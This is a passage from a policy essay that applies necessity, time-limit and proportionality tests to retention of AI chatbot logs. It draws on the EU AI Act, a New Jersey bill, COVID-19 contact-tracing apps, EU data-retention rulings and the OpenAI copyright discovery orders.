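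The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, so a data protection rule could require earlier deletion. It is less clear whether an operator could rely on the GDPR's general principle alone to delete a log after two months, because that principle sets no specific period that would clearly override the six-month minimum.

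In at least one case, the AI Act requires personal data to be deleted when the justification for holding it fails, whatever the date. Police who use a high-risk system to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority, which they must request within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop that use at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

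The July amendment, by contrast, added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, order an operator to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power covers, among others, many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The best-known chatbots fit this description. The article sets no maximum retention period. Like a court order to preserve chats for a lawsuit, such an order could override a company's normal deletion schedule, so the office should name an end date in each order and give reasons for any extension.

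### Later start dates and exempt systems

None of these logging duties applies yet. They would have applied to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them took effect on July 27. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027. For systems in products covered by EU safety law, they will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than before.

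The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that supervise and certify systems, which made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected. The lack of standards can also undermine scientific validity, because a company that does not know which events matter may log the wrong ones for years. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of much the same uncertainty. The delay is therefore defensible, but people whom these systems assess must wait another 16 months for a guaranteed record of what happened.

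Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the requirements cover a stand-alone system sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 could therefore run for a decade without the required logs, as long as its design stays much the same. This gives its provider a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but the exemption for the rest is open-ended, which is as hard to defend as an open-ended monitoring duty.

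### Reviews that cannot end anything

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the technology and its risks. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must evaluate matters such as transparency and the effectiveness of supervision. It must also report on the whole act by August 2, 2029, and then every four years. The table lists these reviews alongside the other time limits.

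| Clock | What the AI Act provides for high-risk systems | Is there an end? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| Tool | Logging and monitoring over the system's lifetime | Only when the system goes out of use |
| Records | At least six months for logs | Only through other law, chiefly the GDPR for personal data |
| Review | Every year for the two lists, every four years for wider questions | No, because the duties continue unless legislators amend the act |

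The Commission will have little evidence for its early reviews, because by August 2028 the logging duty will have applied to stand-alone systems for only eight months and will have only just begun for products. By the 2029 report, there will be 20 months of experience with stand-alone systems, which is enough to ask how often anyone used a log to find a fault or settle a complaint. But Article 112 does not list the retention period among the topics for these reviews, so the Commission could complete every review without considering whether six months is right.

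The Commission proposed the AI Act and contains the AI Office, so it is not the independent reviewer that Morley and colleagues wanted. Article 112 does require it to consider the views of the European Parliament and other bodies, and to publish the 2029 report, so outsiders can check its reasoning. Even if the report were critical, the duty would continue unchanged until the Commission proposed an amendment and the legislators passed it.

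### New Jersey's two-year cap

Unlike the AI Act, which sets no maximum in years, New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would generally forbid companies to keep chat logs for more than two years, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Legislators introduced the bill on October 5, 2026, and a committee advanced it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November. Companies that broke its specified requirements could face penalties of $5,000 per violation, and users could sue.

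The New Jersey bill follows a model text by three advocacy groups, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), but the model's limit is ten years. That is surprisingly weak for groups that campaign for privacy. Under the model, a company could still hold a 13-year-old's conversations when she was 23, while New Jersey's version would require deletion by the time she was 15. EPIC, one of the three groups, nevertheless presents privacy as a main purpose of the bill, and its counsel testified that the bill would limit how far companies can exploit what people tell chatbots.

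Retention length is only part of the comparison, because the model also protects chat logs in other ways. It bans their sale and their use for advertising, lets users download their own, and requires the government to obtain a wiretap warrant before compelling a company to hand them over. These rules reduce the harm a stored conversation can do, but they cannot protect it from a thief as well as deletion can.

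A two-year cap on its own still does not fit the time-limit principle well, because the principle would base the retention period on a purpose. Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days to look for misuse. A company that needs the same period could keep its logs for about another 23 months without breaking the cap. The model bill also allows longer retention when another law requires it, so a second statute could remove the limit for some records.

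There may be a better argument for two years. The bill would make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause, and New Jersey generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury. The conversation may be the best evidence an injured user has. But the two-year limit is only a maximum, so a company that expected lawsuits could delete its logs after a week. The AI Act sets a minimum but no maximum. A legislature could close both gaps by setting a minimum and a maximum for the same record, and by letting users save their own copy before it is deleted.

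The European and American rules would rarely conflict, because most everyday chatbots are not high-risk systems under the AI Act. A company whose chatbot screened job applicants in both places could satisfy both sets of rules by keeping each log for between six months and two years.

### A danger with no foreseeable end

A government can switch off its epidemic app when the wave subsides, but the risk of AI misuse has no comparable end point. As long as capable models exist, someone may use them to break into computers or to seek help with a weapon, and newer models may be more dangerous than the ones they replace. A sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless legislators renew it, would then remove the protection while the danger remained. On this view, AI monitoring should not have an end date.

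Part of this objection is mistaken about end dates, which set when someone must make the case for a measure again. The British Parliament did not know in March 2020 when the epidemic would be over, but it still chose a limit of two years. A legislature can set such a date for a danger of any length, including one it expects to be permanent.

The objection also applies to only some of the time limits. A permanent danger may justify a permanent legal power, but it doesn't justify permanent records. Shoplifting will always exist, yet a shop can overwrite its camera footage every month, because last year's footage does nothing to stop next week's thief. A permanent danger also doesn't justify keeping the same tool, because a tool that is necessary now may be needlessly intrusive a year later. Less intrusive methods can appear quickly, as they did within months of Anthropic's 30-day rule.

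Accidental lapses remain a serious worry. Legislators miss deadlines because they run out of time or disagree about something else, and a measure can then lapse even though most of them wanted to keep it. In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of communications began to apply to messaging services. This created a gap in legal authority, and Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU for known child abuse images. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted 58% fewer reports from the EU over the following 18 weeks. The drop means that the authorities learned of less abuse, not that less took place, and opponents of sunset clauses fear this loss of information.

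### What happens when sunset clauses come due

Defenders of time limits can reply that a sunset clause need not end a useful measure, since it requires the measure's supporters to justify renewing it. Whether this works depends on how legislators behave when the measure is due to expire.

Legislatures often renew temporary measures with little resistance. The House of Commons voted to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and it approved the last renewal in October 2021 without a recorded vote. Members had to accept or reject the provisions together, so they could vote against the detention powers only by also voting against sick pay. Ministers dropped some provisions early, but the act ended because of its two-year limit rather than any of the six-monthly votes.

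An older British law lasted much longer. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and set it to expire after six months. Parliament then renewed or re-enacted those powers for a quarter of a century, before replacing them with a permanent law in 2000.

The EU's response to the gap in scanning was also temporary. A 2021 regulation allowed messaging and email services to scan voluntarily for child abuse material until August 3, 2024. Legislators hoped to agree on a permanent law by then, but they did not, and in 2024 they extended the permission to April 3, 2026. A few months before the extension, the Commission had reported that the data from companies and governments were too incomplete to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. If the burden of proof had really rested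 on those who wanted to renew, the missing data should have counted against them, but avoiding another gap seems to have mattered more.

The American record is more mixed. The Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended one of the others, which let the government obtain business records. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using that provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the provision came up for renewal two years later, Congress extended it only after banning the bulk collection. The provision lapsed in March 2020 because the House and the Senate failed to agree on another extension, but investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier.

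These prominent cases cannot show how often sunset clauses lead to renewal, but they suggest that a deadline is more effective when the relevant facts are known beforehand and legislators can vote on each power separately. The bulk collection of phone records ended when the public had learned new facts and Congress faced a deadline. The facts alone might have led only to hearings, because the program's supporters could have blocked a bill to end it. The deadline meant that supporters also needed a majority to continue it. The British votes had a deadline, but members could not vote on each power separately. In the EU, the evidence was not available until after the deadline.

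### A renewal rule that leaves some protection in place

Mandatory review serves the purpose of the time-limit principle only if the review can change the outcome. Under Article 112, the duties continue if nobody acts, so those who want less monitoring carry the burden of getting them changed. An ordinary sunset clause shifts that burden to those who want monitoring to continue, but monitoring may lapse by accident if it isn't renewed in time. A legislature can avoid choosing between these defaults by having only the most intrusive part of the measure expire on the set date.

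Suppose a law requires chatbot companies to keep the full text of flagged conversations for 90 days. After three years, this duty could automatically narrow to the date, the category of risk and the action the company took, unless the legislature votes to keep the full-text requirement. If legislators deadlocked, investigators would lose useful detail, but the companies' detectors would still run and regulators could still count what they found. Supporters of the full-text requirement would have a strong reason to gather evidence before it expired. An independent body could publish its assessment six months before the expiry so that legislators would not have to vote without data, as those in the EU did.

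Such a rule would exempt most technical monitoring, since a log of outages and error codes that reveals nothing about anyone needs no time limit. This answers much of the worry about smoke alarms, which don't record conversations. The renewal vote should also not change the limit on each record. If a legislature renewed the 90-day rule ten times, chatbot monitoring would last more than 30 years, but no company would have to keep any conversation for more than 90 days.

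The interval between votes should depend on how fast the facts change. Four years, the AI Act's usual cycle, may suit a medical device whose design is stable, but it is too long for a rule about general-purpose chatbots, where less intrusive methods can appear within months. Yearly votes have drawbacks too, because companies must build systems they may soon have to change, and legislators who face the same question every few months may stop reading the evidence, as the last vote on the Coronavirus Act suggests. A full vote every two or three years would be reasonable for chatbots, with the independent body able to call an earlier one if a less intrusive method is shown to work.

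## Proportionality: is the intrusion worth the benefit?

A measure can pass the tests of validity, necessity and time limits and still be unacceptable because it is disproportionate. Suppose a city puts microphones in its bus shelters to catch vandals. The microphones work, no milder method catches as many people, and the city deletes each recording after a day. Most passengers would say that scratched glass is too small a problem to justify recording their conversations.

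### Two meanings of the word

For Morley and colleagues, proportionality is one principle of four. Courts in Germany, Canada and much of Europe use the same word for a complete test with four stages:

1. **Legitimate aim:** the measure serves a purpose that the law accepts.
2. **Suitability:** the measure helps to achieve that purpose.
3. **Necessity:** no milder measure would achieve it about as well.
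4. **Balance:** the benefit is large enough to justify the intrusion. Lawyers call this stage proportionality in the strict sense.

Bassan (2022), in *A Proportionality-Based Framework for Government Regulation of Digital Tracing Apps*, applied the last three stages to contact-tracing apps. Bassan thought that privacy lawyers, who had mostly asked whether an app protected its users' data, had overlooked how a policy built on such apps would affect society. At the balancing stage, Bassan compared the apps with stay-at-home orders and with tracing by interview, and concluded that apps were less proportionate than interviews. A year later, Kendall and colleagues published their estimate of the deaths averted by the NHS app. Their estimate strengthens the case for apps in that comparison, at least for places where interviewers could not keep up.

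The courts' proportionality test covers most of the four-principle test. Scientific validity is close to the courts' suitability stage, and necessity appears in both tests. Time limits fall under the courts' necessity stage, because a measure fails that stage if it lasts longer than its purpose requires. The courts also start by requiring a legitimate aim, while Morley and colleagues leave questions about purpose to the rest of their checklist.

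Because of this overlap, an assessor can count one fault several times. A detector that flags conversations almost at random fails on validity. For Morley and colleagues, that also makes it unnecessary, and it is disproportionate because it has no benefit to set against the intrusion. It would have three failures on a scorecard, while a detector that works well but shows strangers people's most private conversations might have only one, although it could do more harm. The courts avoid this problem by taking the stages in order and stopping at the first failure. Anyone who applies the four principles should do the same instead of adding up the results.

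The strength of the evidence properly matters at two stages. A measure passes the suitability stage if it helps to some extent, while the balancing stage considers how much it helps. A program that scans ten million conversations and prevents one stolen password a year is suitable for preventing theft, but it would be unlikely to pass the balancing stage.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make the last stage more precise. In *The Weight Formula* (2007), he expressed the balance between two principles as a fraction. For privacy and safety, it is

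(I × W × R for privacy) / (I × W × R for safety)

The letters have the same meaning on both sides:

- *I* is the degree of interference. For privacy, it measures how badly the measure intrudes, and for safety, how much safety would suffer without the measure. A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4.
- *W* is the abstract weight of the principle, apart from the facts of the case. Life, for example, weighs more than property. If the two weights are equal, they cancel out.
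- *R* is the reliability of the assumptions behind the score. It is 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

The monitoring is justified if the result is below 1, because safety then outweighs privacy, but not if it is above 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, and Alexy would leave the choice to the legislature.

Alexy used tobacco to illustrate the three degrees of interference. Making manufacturers print health warnings interferes only lightly with their freedom to do business. Banning cigarette machines is a moderate interference, and banning all tobacco products is a serious one.

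The table applies the formula to three invented monitoring rules, with equal abstract weights and an intrusion that is certain to occur.

| Rule | Privacy | Safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company keeps every conversation in full, and nobody has tested whether this prevents serious harm | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 4, so privacy prevails |
| A company keeps only the date and risk category of flagged conversations, and a pilot suggests that this helps | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1/2, so monitoring prevails |
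| A company keeps flagged conversations in full for a month, and a pilot suggests that this helps | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1, a tie |

The danger is equally serious in all three rows. The outcomes differ because of the level of intrusion and the strength of the evidence, and a company can reduce the intrusion and strengthen the evidence.

Storing a conversation intrudes on privacy even if the conversation is never stolen. Opponents of monitoring who cite the risk of theft have to give that harm less weight because it is uncertain, just as supporters do with uncertain benefits.

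The obvious objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are, because no unit measures both a loss of privacy and a gain in safety. The American judge Antonin Scalia, criticizing a balancing test in an interstate trade case, compared it to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

The choice of scale can decide a case. If the three degrees scored 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the tie in the table would become 2 / (3 × 1/2), or about 1.3, and privacy would prevail even though the monitoring was the same. The other two rows would have the same outcome as before, so the formula is most trustworthy when the result is far from 1.

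Alexy replied that the numbers only stand for judgments, which people must defend with arguments. People compare how serious the loss to privacy and the loss to safety would be, rather than measuring privacy against safety directly, and they can often agree that a printed warning is a light burden and a total ban a serious one. This answers part of the objection. When two people disagree about how serious an intrusion is, the formula cannot settle which of them is right, but they can use it to see that they disagree about seriousness and not, for example, about the quality of a pilot study.

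The formula also has no step that turns many light interferences into a serious one. If a company briefly stores the harmless messages of 20 million people, the interference with each of them may be light. Whoever assigns the scores has to decide whether the number of people matters, and European judges have decided that it does.

### Norway's Smittestopp

Norway's public health institute launched the contact-tracing app Smittestopp in April 2020. The app recorded users' locations by GPS and their contacts by Bluetooth, and sent both to a central database that kept them for 30 days. The institute wanted the data both to warn people and to study how the population moved.

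In June, the Norwegian data protection authority announced that it intended to temporarily ban the app from processing personal data. By then, infections in Norway were low, and only about 600,000 of its 5.4 million people were actively using the app. Warnings were still being tested in three municipalities, so most users were giving up their location data without any chance of receiving an alert. The authority found that the institute had not shown why it needed GPS. It also objected that users could not agree to contact tracing without contributing to the research.

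The authority concluded that the intrusion was out of proportion to the benefit. The institute disagreed, arguing that a pause would leave Norway less prepared for a new wave, but it stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. The authority confirmed the temporary ban in July.

In Alexy's terms, the two bodies disagreed mainly about the safety side. The institute focused on the app's possible benefit in a future wave, while the authority gave more weight to what it was achieving that June. The authority had the better case, because a government can prepare for a wave without recording everyone's movements until it comes. However, whether the app needed GPS is a question of necessity, and its lack of active warnings is a question of suitability. The authority weighed these together with the other factors, so its decision does not show how it would have judged an app that failed only the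 balancing test.

Researchers later used the data to measure how well the app had worked. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* estimated its technical efficacy at about 80%, and found that manual tracing would have missed at least 11% of the close contacts the app discovered. The ban was still reasonable given what the authority knew in June, and good detection could not make up for the small number of users. In December 2020, the institute released a new Smittestopp, which used only Bluetooth and matched contacts on the phone. Infections were rising again, so the second version offered a larger benefit for a smaller intrusion.

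### The EU rulings on communications data

The EU's highest court has spent more than a decade considering whether governments may make companies keep records about everybody in case the police need some of them later, which is a much closer parallel to AI logs. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what people said, and to keep the records for between six months and two years.

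The Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It accepted that the records served a legitimate aim and could help the police investigate serious crime. But the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. It set no proper limits on who could see the records, and it did not base how long they were stored on how useful they were. The judges also reasoned that such records, taken together, can reveal a person's habits, movements and friendships, and that people who know about them are likely to feel constantly watched.

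Several governments kept similar national laws, and in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) the court ruled that EU law does not allow general and indiscriminate data retention to fight crime. A state could still require companies to keep data about particular groups or places with a link to serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court added an exception for a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A government may then order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. France has declared such a threat and renewed the declaration each year, so an exception meant for particular dangers can become routine.

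In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court also rejected a broad German law that limited retention to four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other records, because even a few weeks of records can support precise conclusions about someone's life. But the full court became more permissive in April 2024, in a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. It held that a state may require general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, even to pursue people who download films illegally. The companies must store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life.

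These rulings measure an intrusion partly by what someone could learn from the records, and a chat log can reveal a lot. The judges found that the 2006 directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, partly because it did not cover the content of communications. If it had, the court could have tolerated its effect on privacy even less. A law requiring AI companies to keep every conversation would cover content.

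The comparison is limited because the rulings concern duties that states impose on communications companies, while a chatbot provider that keeps prompts for its own purposes falls mainly under the GDPR. A provider's logs may also be more useful for stopping misuse of its own service than phone records are for stopping crime in general. Even so, a legislature that wanted general retention of chats would have to explain why courts should accept it after rejecting the retention of phone records for ten weeks. A duty to keep only flagged conversations would be easier to defend if the flags were accurate enough to count as a link to serious harm.

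### TraceTogether and the police

All these bodies weighed a measure against its stated purpose. If someone uses the records for another purpose after the decision, the intrusion grows, and the people who agreed to the original terms have no chance to reconsider.

This happened with Singapore's TraceTogether. In June 2020, the minister responsible for the app, Vivian Balakrishnan, assured the public that its data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when more than three quarters of residents had the app or a matching token, another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. They had already done so in a murder investigation. Balakrishnan said that he had not thought of that law when he made his assurance.

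In February, parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law was stricter than the previous rules, which let police request the data in any criminal investigation, but it also made police use permanent policy after the government had promised it would not happen.

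Police access in a murder case may well be proportionate on its own, since the police can also search the suspect's home. But residents had accepted the app as a health measure, and a record of everyone they had been near is a greater intrusion once detectives can read it. Australia's parliament handled this better by making it a crime to use COVIDSafe data for almost anything except contact tracing. The police could not get the data even with a warrant.

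Repurposing also went in the other direction, from security to public health. Sekalala and colleagues describe how Pakistan's government traced suspected COVID-19 cases with an anti-terrorism system designed by its spy agency. They also cite reports that Israel, Kenya, Mexico and Turkey analyzed telecommunications data under the label of contact tracing. Once a record or tool exists, reusing it takes little effort, and officials facing an urgent problem will probably find a new use for it.

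### The order to keep deleted chats

Copyright litigation has had a similar effect on ChatGPT's records. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news organizations brought similar cases. The best evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced was in its users' conversations.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. The company did not say it would. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete "until further order of the Court", even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

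According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), the court considered it too early to weigh proportionality. Two weeks later, Judge Wang told the parties that the order to keep deleted chats was "not forever" and that the conversations would not become public, as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September, and by October the parties had agreed to wind down the order.

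A court has a good argument for pausing deletion for days or weeks while it weighs the intrusion against the benefit, because it cannot recover data that the company has destroyed. This pause, however, lasted more than four months and affected people who had pressed "delete" and had nothing to do with the case.

A milder order was possible. The judge was concerned about bias because people who delete their chats may differ from people who keep them. For example, someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might want to delete the chat. Keeping a random sample of the chats due for deletion would have addressed this concern, and the parties eventually settled for a sample of the other logs.

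The parties still dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the news organizations alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting logs, including more than a million that they had selected as evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also alleged that OpenAI had long had tools for finding their articles in conversations, although it told the court in January 2025 that it could not pick out the relevant chats for preservation. If this is true, the court could have issued a much narrower order from the start, and OpenAI's own account of its abilities exposed its users to the broader one. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

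### The 20 million conversations

The news organizations first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list that showed dates and similar details but no content. In October 2025, they asked for the whole sample, but OpenAI offered to search it for their articles and hand over the matches.

OpenAI (2025) made two arguments in its objection to the district court. The first was that the benefit would be small, because the plaintiffs themselves had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant to their claims. For the rest, OpenAI proposed to give them statistics about how people used ChatGPT, without the text.

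OpenAI's second argument was about the intrusion. It was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the conversations, but not other private details. A chat about someone's debts or immigration status is still private without a name on it. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chat logs, and asked why people outside the case deserved less protection.

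Wang had found that all 20 million conversations were relevant. Those that reproduced articles supported the plaintiffs' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's defense, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. She called the users' privacy concerns sincere but thought that removing identifying details minimized the burden on users.

On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* (2026) reported that he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He considered users' privacy interest weaker than in a case about wiretapped phone calls, because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery (the stage at which each side obtains evidence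 from the other).

American discovery differs from the courts' staged test on that last point. Under the federal rules, discovery must be "proportional to the needs of the case", so a judge compares its burden with its likely benefit but does not first have to rule out a less intrusive way of getting the same evidence. Stein may therefore have applied American law correctly to an order that would fail the necessity stage.

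The less intrusive method was probably good enough. Measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces articles requires searching all 20 million conversations, but not reading most of them. The plaintiffs had a fair reason not to leave the search to OpenAI, which had the most to lose from the result. But a neutral expert appointed by the court could have searched the whole sample, then given both sides the matches and a few thousand random conversations to check the method.

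OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, but its redaction software had made more than 19 billion deletions, about 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. As with the NHS app, protecting users' privacy had made the data less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that tight access controls prevent the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant to the case. Those controls reduce the intrusion more reliably than the redactions did, because they limit what the lawyers can do with private details the software missed.

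### A further 88 million

The news organizations then asked for another collection of conversations, within days of learning more about it from an OpenAI witness in January 2026. By their account, OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations by June 2023 and removed the identifying details, as part of an internal project on how its models reproduce text. On March 9, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two orders together covered 108 million conversations.

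In May, OpenAI said that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025, on a computer set up for examining training data. The plaintiffs cited this as further evidence of obstruction, since the company had spent months opposing the release of the conversations on privacy grounds. Users' private chats had by then been used to test OpenAI's models and as evidence in a lawsuit. Their use in testing made it easier to obtain them as evidence, because the company could no longer argue that preparing the data would take too much work.

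OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in August. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the parties were still waiting for the court to rule on whether training on the articles was fair use. That ruling could decide much of the case without settling whether the court needed so many conversations to reach it.

OpenAI opposed these demands in court and lost, which shows why a company's promise about its records has limited value. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) identifies four ways a stored chat can get out: litigation, referral to the police by the provider, demands by the state, and data breaches. The first three can be lawful, so a provider cannot rule them out in its terms of use. If a business customer controls the storage, that changes who receives the demand, but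 the record still exists.

Anyone weighing a retention rule should therefore include the later uses they can foresee. In the third row of the table above, keeping flagged conversations for a month was a moderate intrusion and the result was a tie. If litigants and the police are likely to obtain those conversations, the intrusion becomes serious, the result rises from 1 to 2, and privacy prevails. A law that barred other uses, as Australia's did, could bring it back down. TraceTogether and the Times case have made such uses foreseeable, so a government can no longer say, as it might have in 2020, that it had not thought of them.

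### Whether recording changes what people say

Monitoring may also do harm even when nobody misuses the records, because people may stop asking questions they know someone could read. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures made millions of people aware of American internet surveillance at once.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Traffic suddenly fell by about a fifth after the 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, and the longer trend also turned downward. Reading these articles is lawful, and most of the readers who stayed away were presumably students or people following the news.

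In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. After June 2013, people searched less for terms that independent raters thought could get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

Both studies compare behavior before and after a single event, so something else that happened that summer could explain part of the change. They also don't show whether people stopped looking for the information or went elsewhere to find it. Not every study found a lasting effect. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) reported that public interest in privacy faded quickly and that few people changed their habits.

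Experiments can better isolate the cause. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes and reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made many of them less willing to voice an opinion they thought others would reject. The effect was strongest among people who considered surveillance justified, so public support for monitoring does not show that monitoring has no effect on speech. But participants only reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

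People may react differently to a machine than to a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health and feelings with an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed a computer was running the interviewer were less afraid of disclosing things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was controlling it. This suggests that the prospect of a human reader may inhibit people more than storage or automated scanning does. Two ChatGPT users made a complaint consistent with this in a proposed class action in September 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (2026) reported their allegation that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

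None of these studies measured what people type into a chatbot after learning that the company keeps it, so the effect on AI users is plausible but unproven. In Alexy's formula, that means a reliability of about 1/2. The possible harm is serious enough to investigate, because someone who is afraid to ask about an overdose or a violent partner may not get the help they need. To test for the effect, a provider could truthfully tell one random group of consenting users that staff may read flagged chats, and another that only software will examine theirs. If the first group asked far fewer questions about health, that loss would count as part of the intrusion on privacy, even if no reviewer ever opened a conversation.

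## Whether a test made for an emergency suits a permanent technology

Anyone who applies the four principles to AI monitoring assumes that a test for pandemic apps also suits a permanent technology. Cédric O, the French digital minister, gave a reason to doubt this when he defended his country's StopCovid app. He said it was not a "peacetime" app and would never have existed without COVID-19. Companies and legislatures, by contrast, intend AI monitoring for use in ordinary times.

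### The argument for transfer

The case for applying the test to AI rests on two premises:

1. The four-principle test protects people when someone collects intrusive data about them for a public benefit.
2. Some AI monitoring collects intrusive data about people for a public benefit.

If both are true, the test applies to that monitoring. No published work appears to make this argument. The closest recent work, *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (2026), covers the reverse case, in which health agencies use AI to watch for disease.

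The second premise is true of a rule that makes a company keep prompts, but not of a rule about server errors. The first is easier to dispute because it omits the word "emergency". If the test was right for tracing apps only because of the pandemic, that is no reason to apply it to AI. The test's origins count against that reading, since the half of the Siracusa Principles that covers ordinary limits on rights also requires necessity and proportionality.

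A more general answer depends on what an emergency changes. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency*, edited by Macnish and Henschke (2023), the ethicist Frej Klem Thomsen distinguishes two views. On the first, an emergency lowers the required ratio of good to harm. In ordinary times a measure might have to do twice as much good as harm, but above some threshold it would need to do only slightly more good than harm. On the second view, which Thomsen defends, the required ratio stays the same and only the stakes are higher.

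An invented example shows a difficulty with the first view. Suppose a measure's benefit must be at least twice its harm, but a lower ratio is enough once the benefit reaches 1,000 units. A measure with 990 units of benefit and 600 of harm fails. A harsher measure with 1,000 units of benefit and 900 of harm passes, although it adds 300 units of harm for only ten more of benefit.

If Thomsen is right, the same test applies in and out of emergencies, and a smaller danger justifies a smaller intrusion. In *Ethics of instantaneous contact tracing using mobile phone apps*, Parker, Fraser and colleagues (2020) asked whether health agencies should use a tracing app against flu every winter. They suggested that this might not be justified unless the app did less harm or worked better than existing flu vaccines. They asked the same questions about flu as about COVID-19, but the available alternatives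 were different.

### Compulsory monitoring

The better answers in Morley and colleagues' checklist describe an app that people install by choice. A law requiring chatbot companies to keep flagged conversations for 90 days would do badly on at least four of the 16 questions, however good its purpose.

| Question | Better answer for an app | The 90-day law |
|---|---|---|
| Is it voluntary? | People choose whether to install it | Anyone who uses a chatbot has to accept the monitoring |
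| Does it require consent? | People choose what to share and can change their minds | Users cannot withhold a flagged conversation |
| Can users erase the data? | Yes, whenever they like | Not for 90 days |
| Is it used for compliance? | Nobody uses it to enforce behavior | The company may suspend the account or tell the police |

The first row is debatable, because the law binds the company and nobody has to use a chatbot. But declining the monitoring means giving up the chatbot, whereas people who declined a tracing app lost only its warnings.

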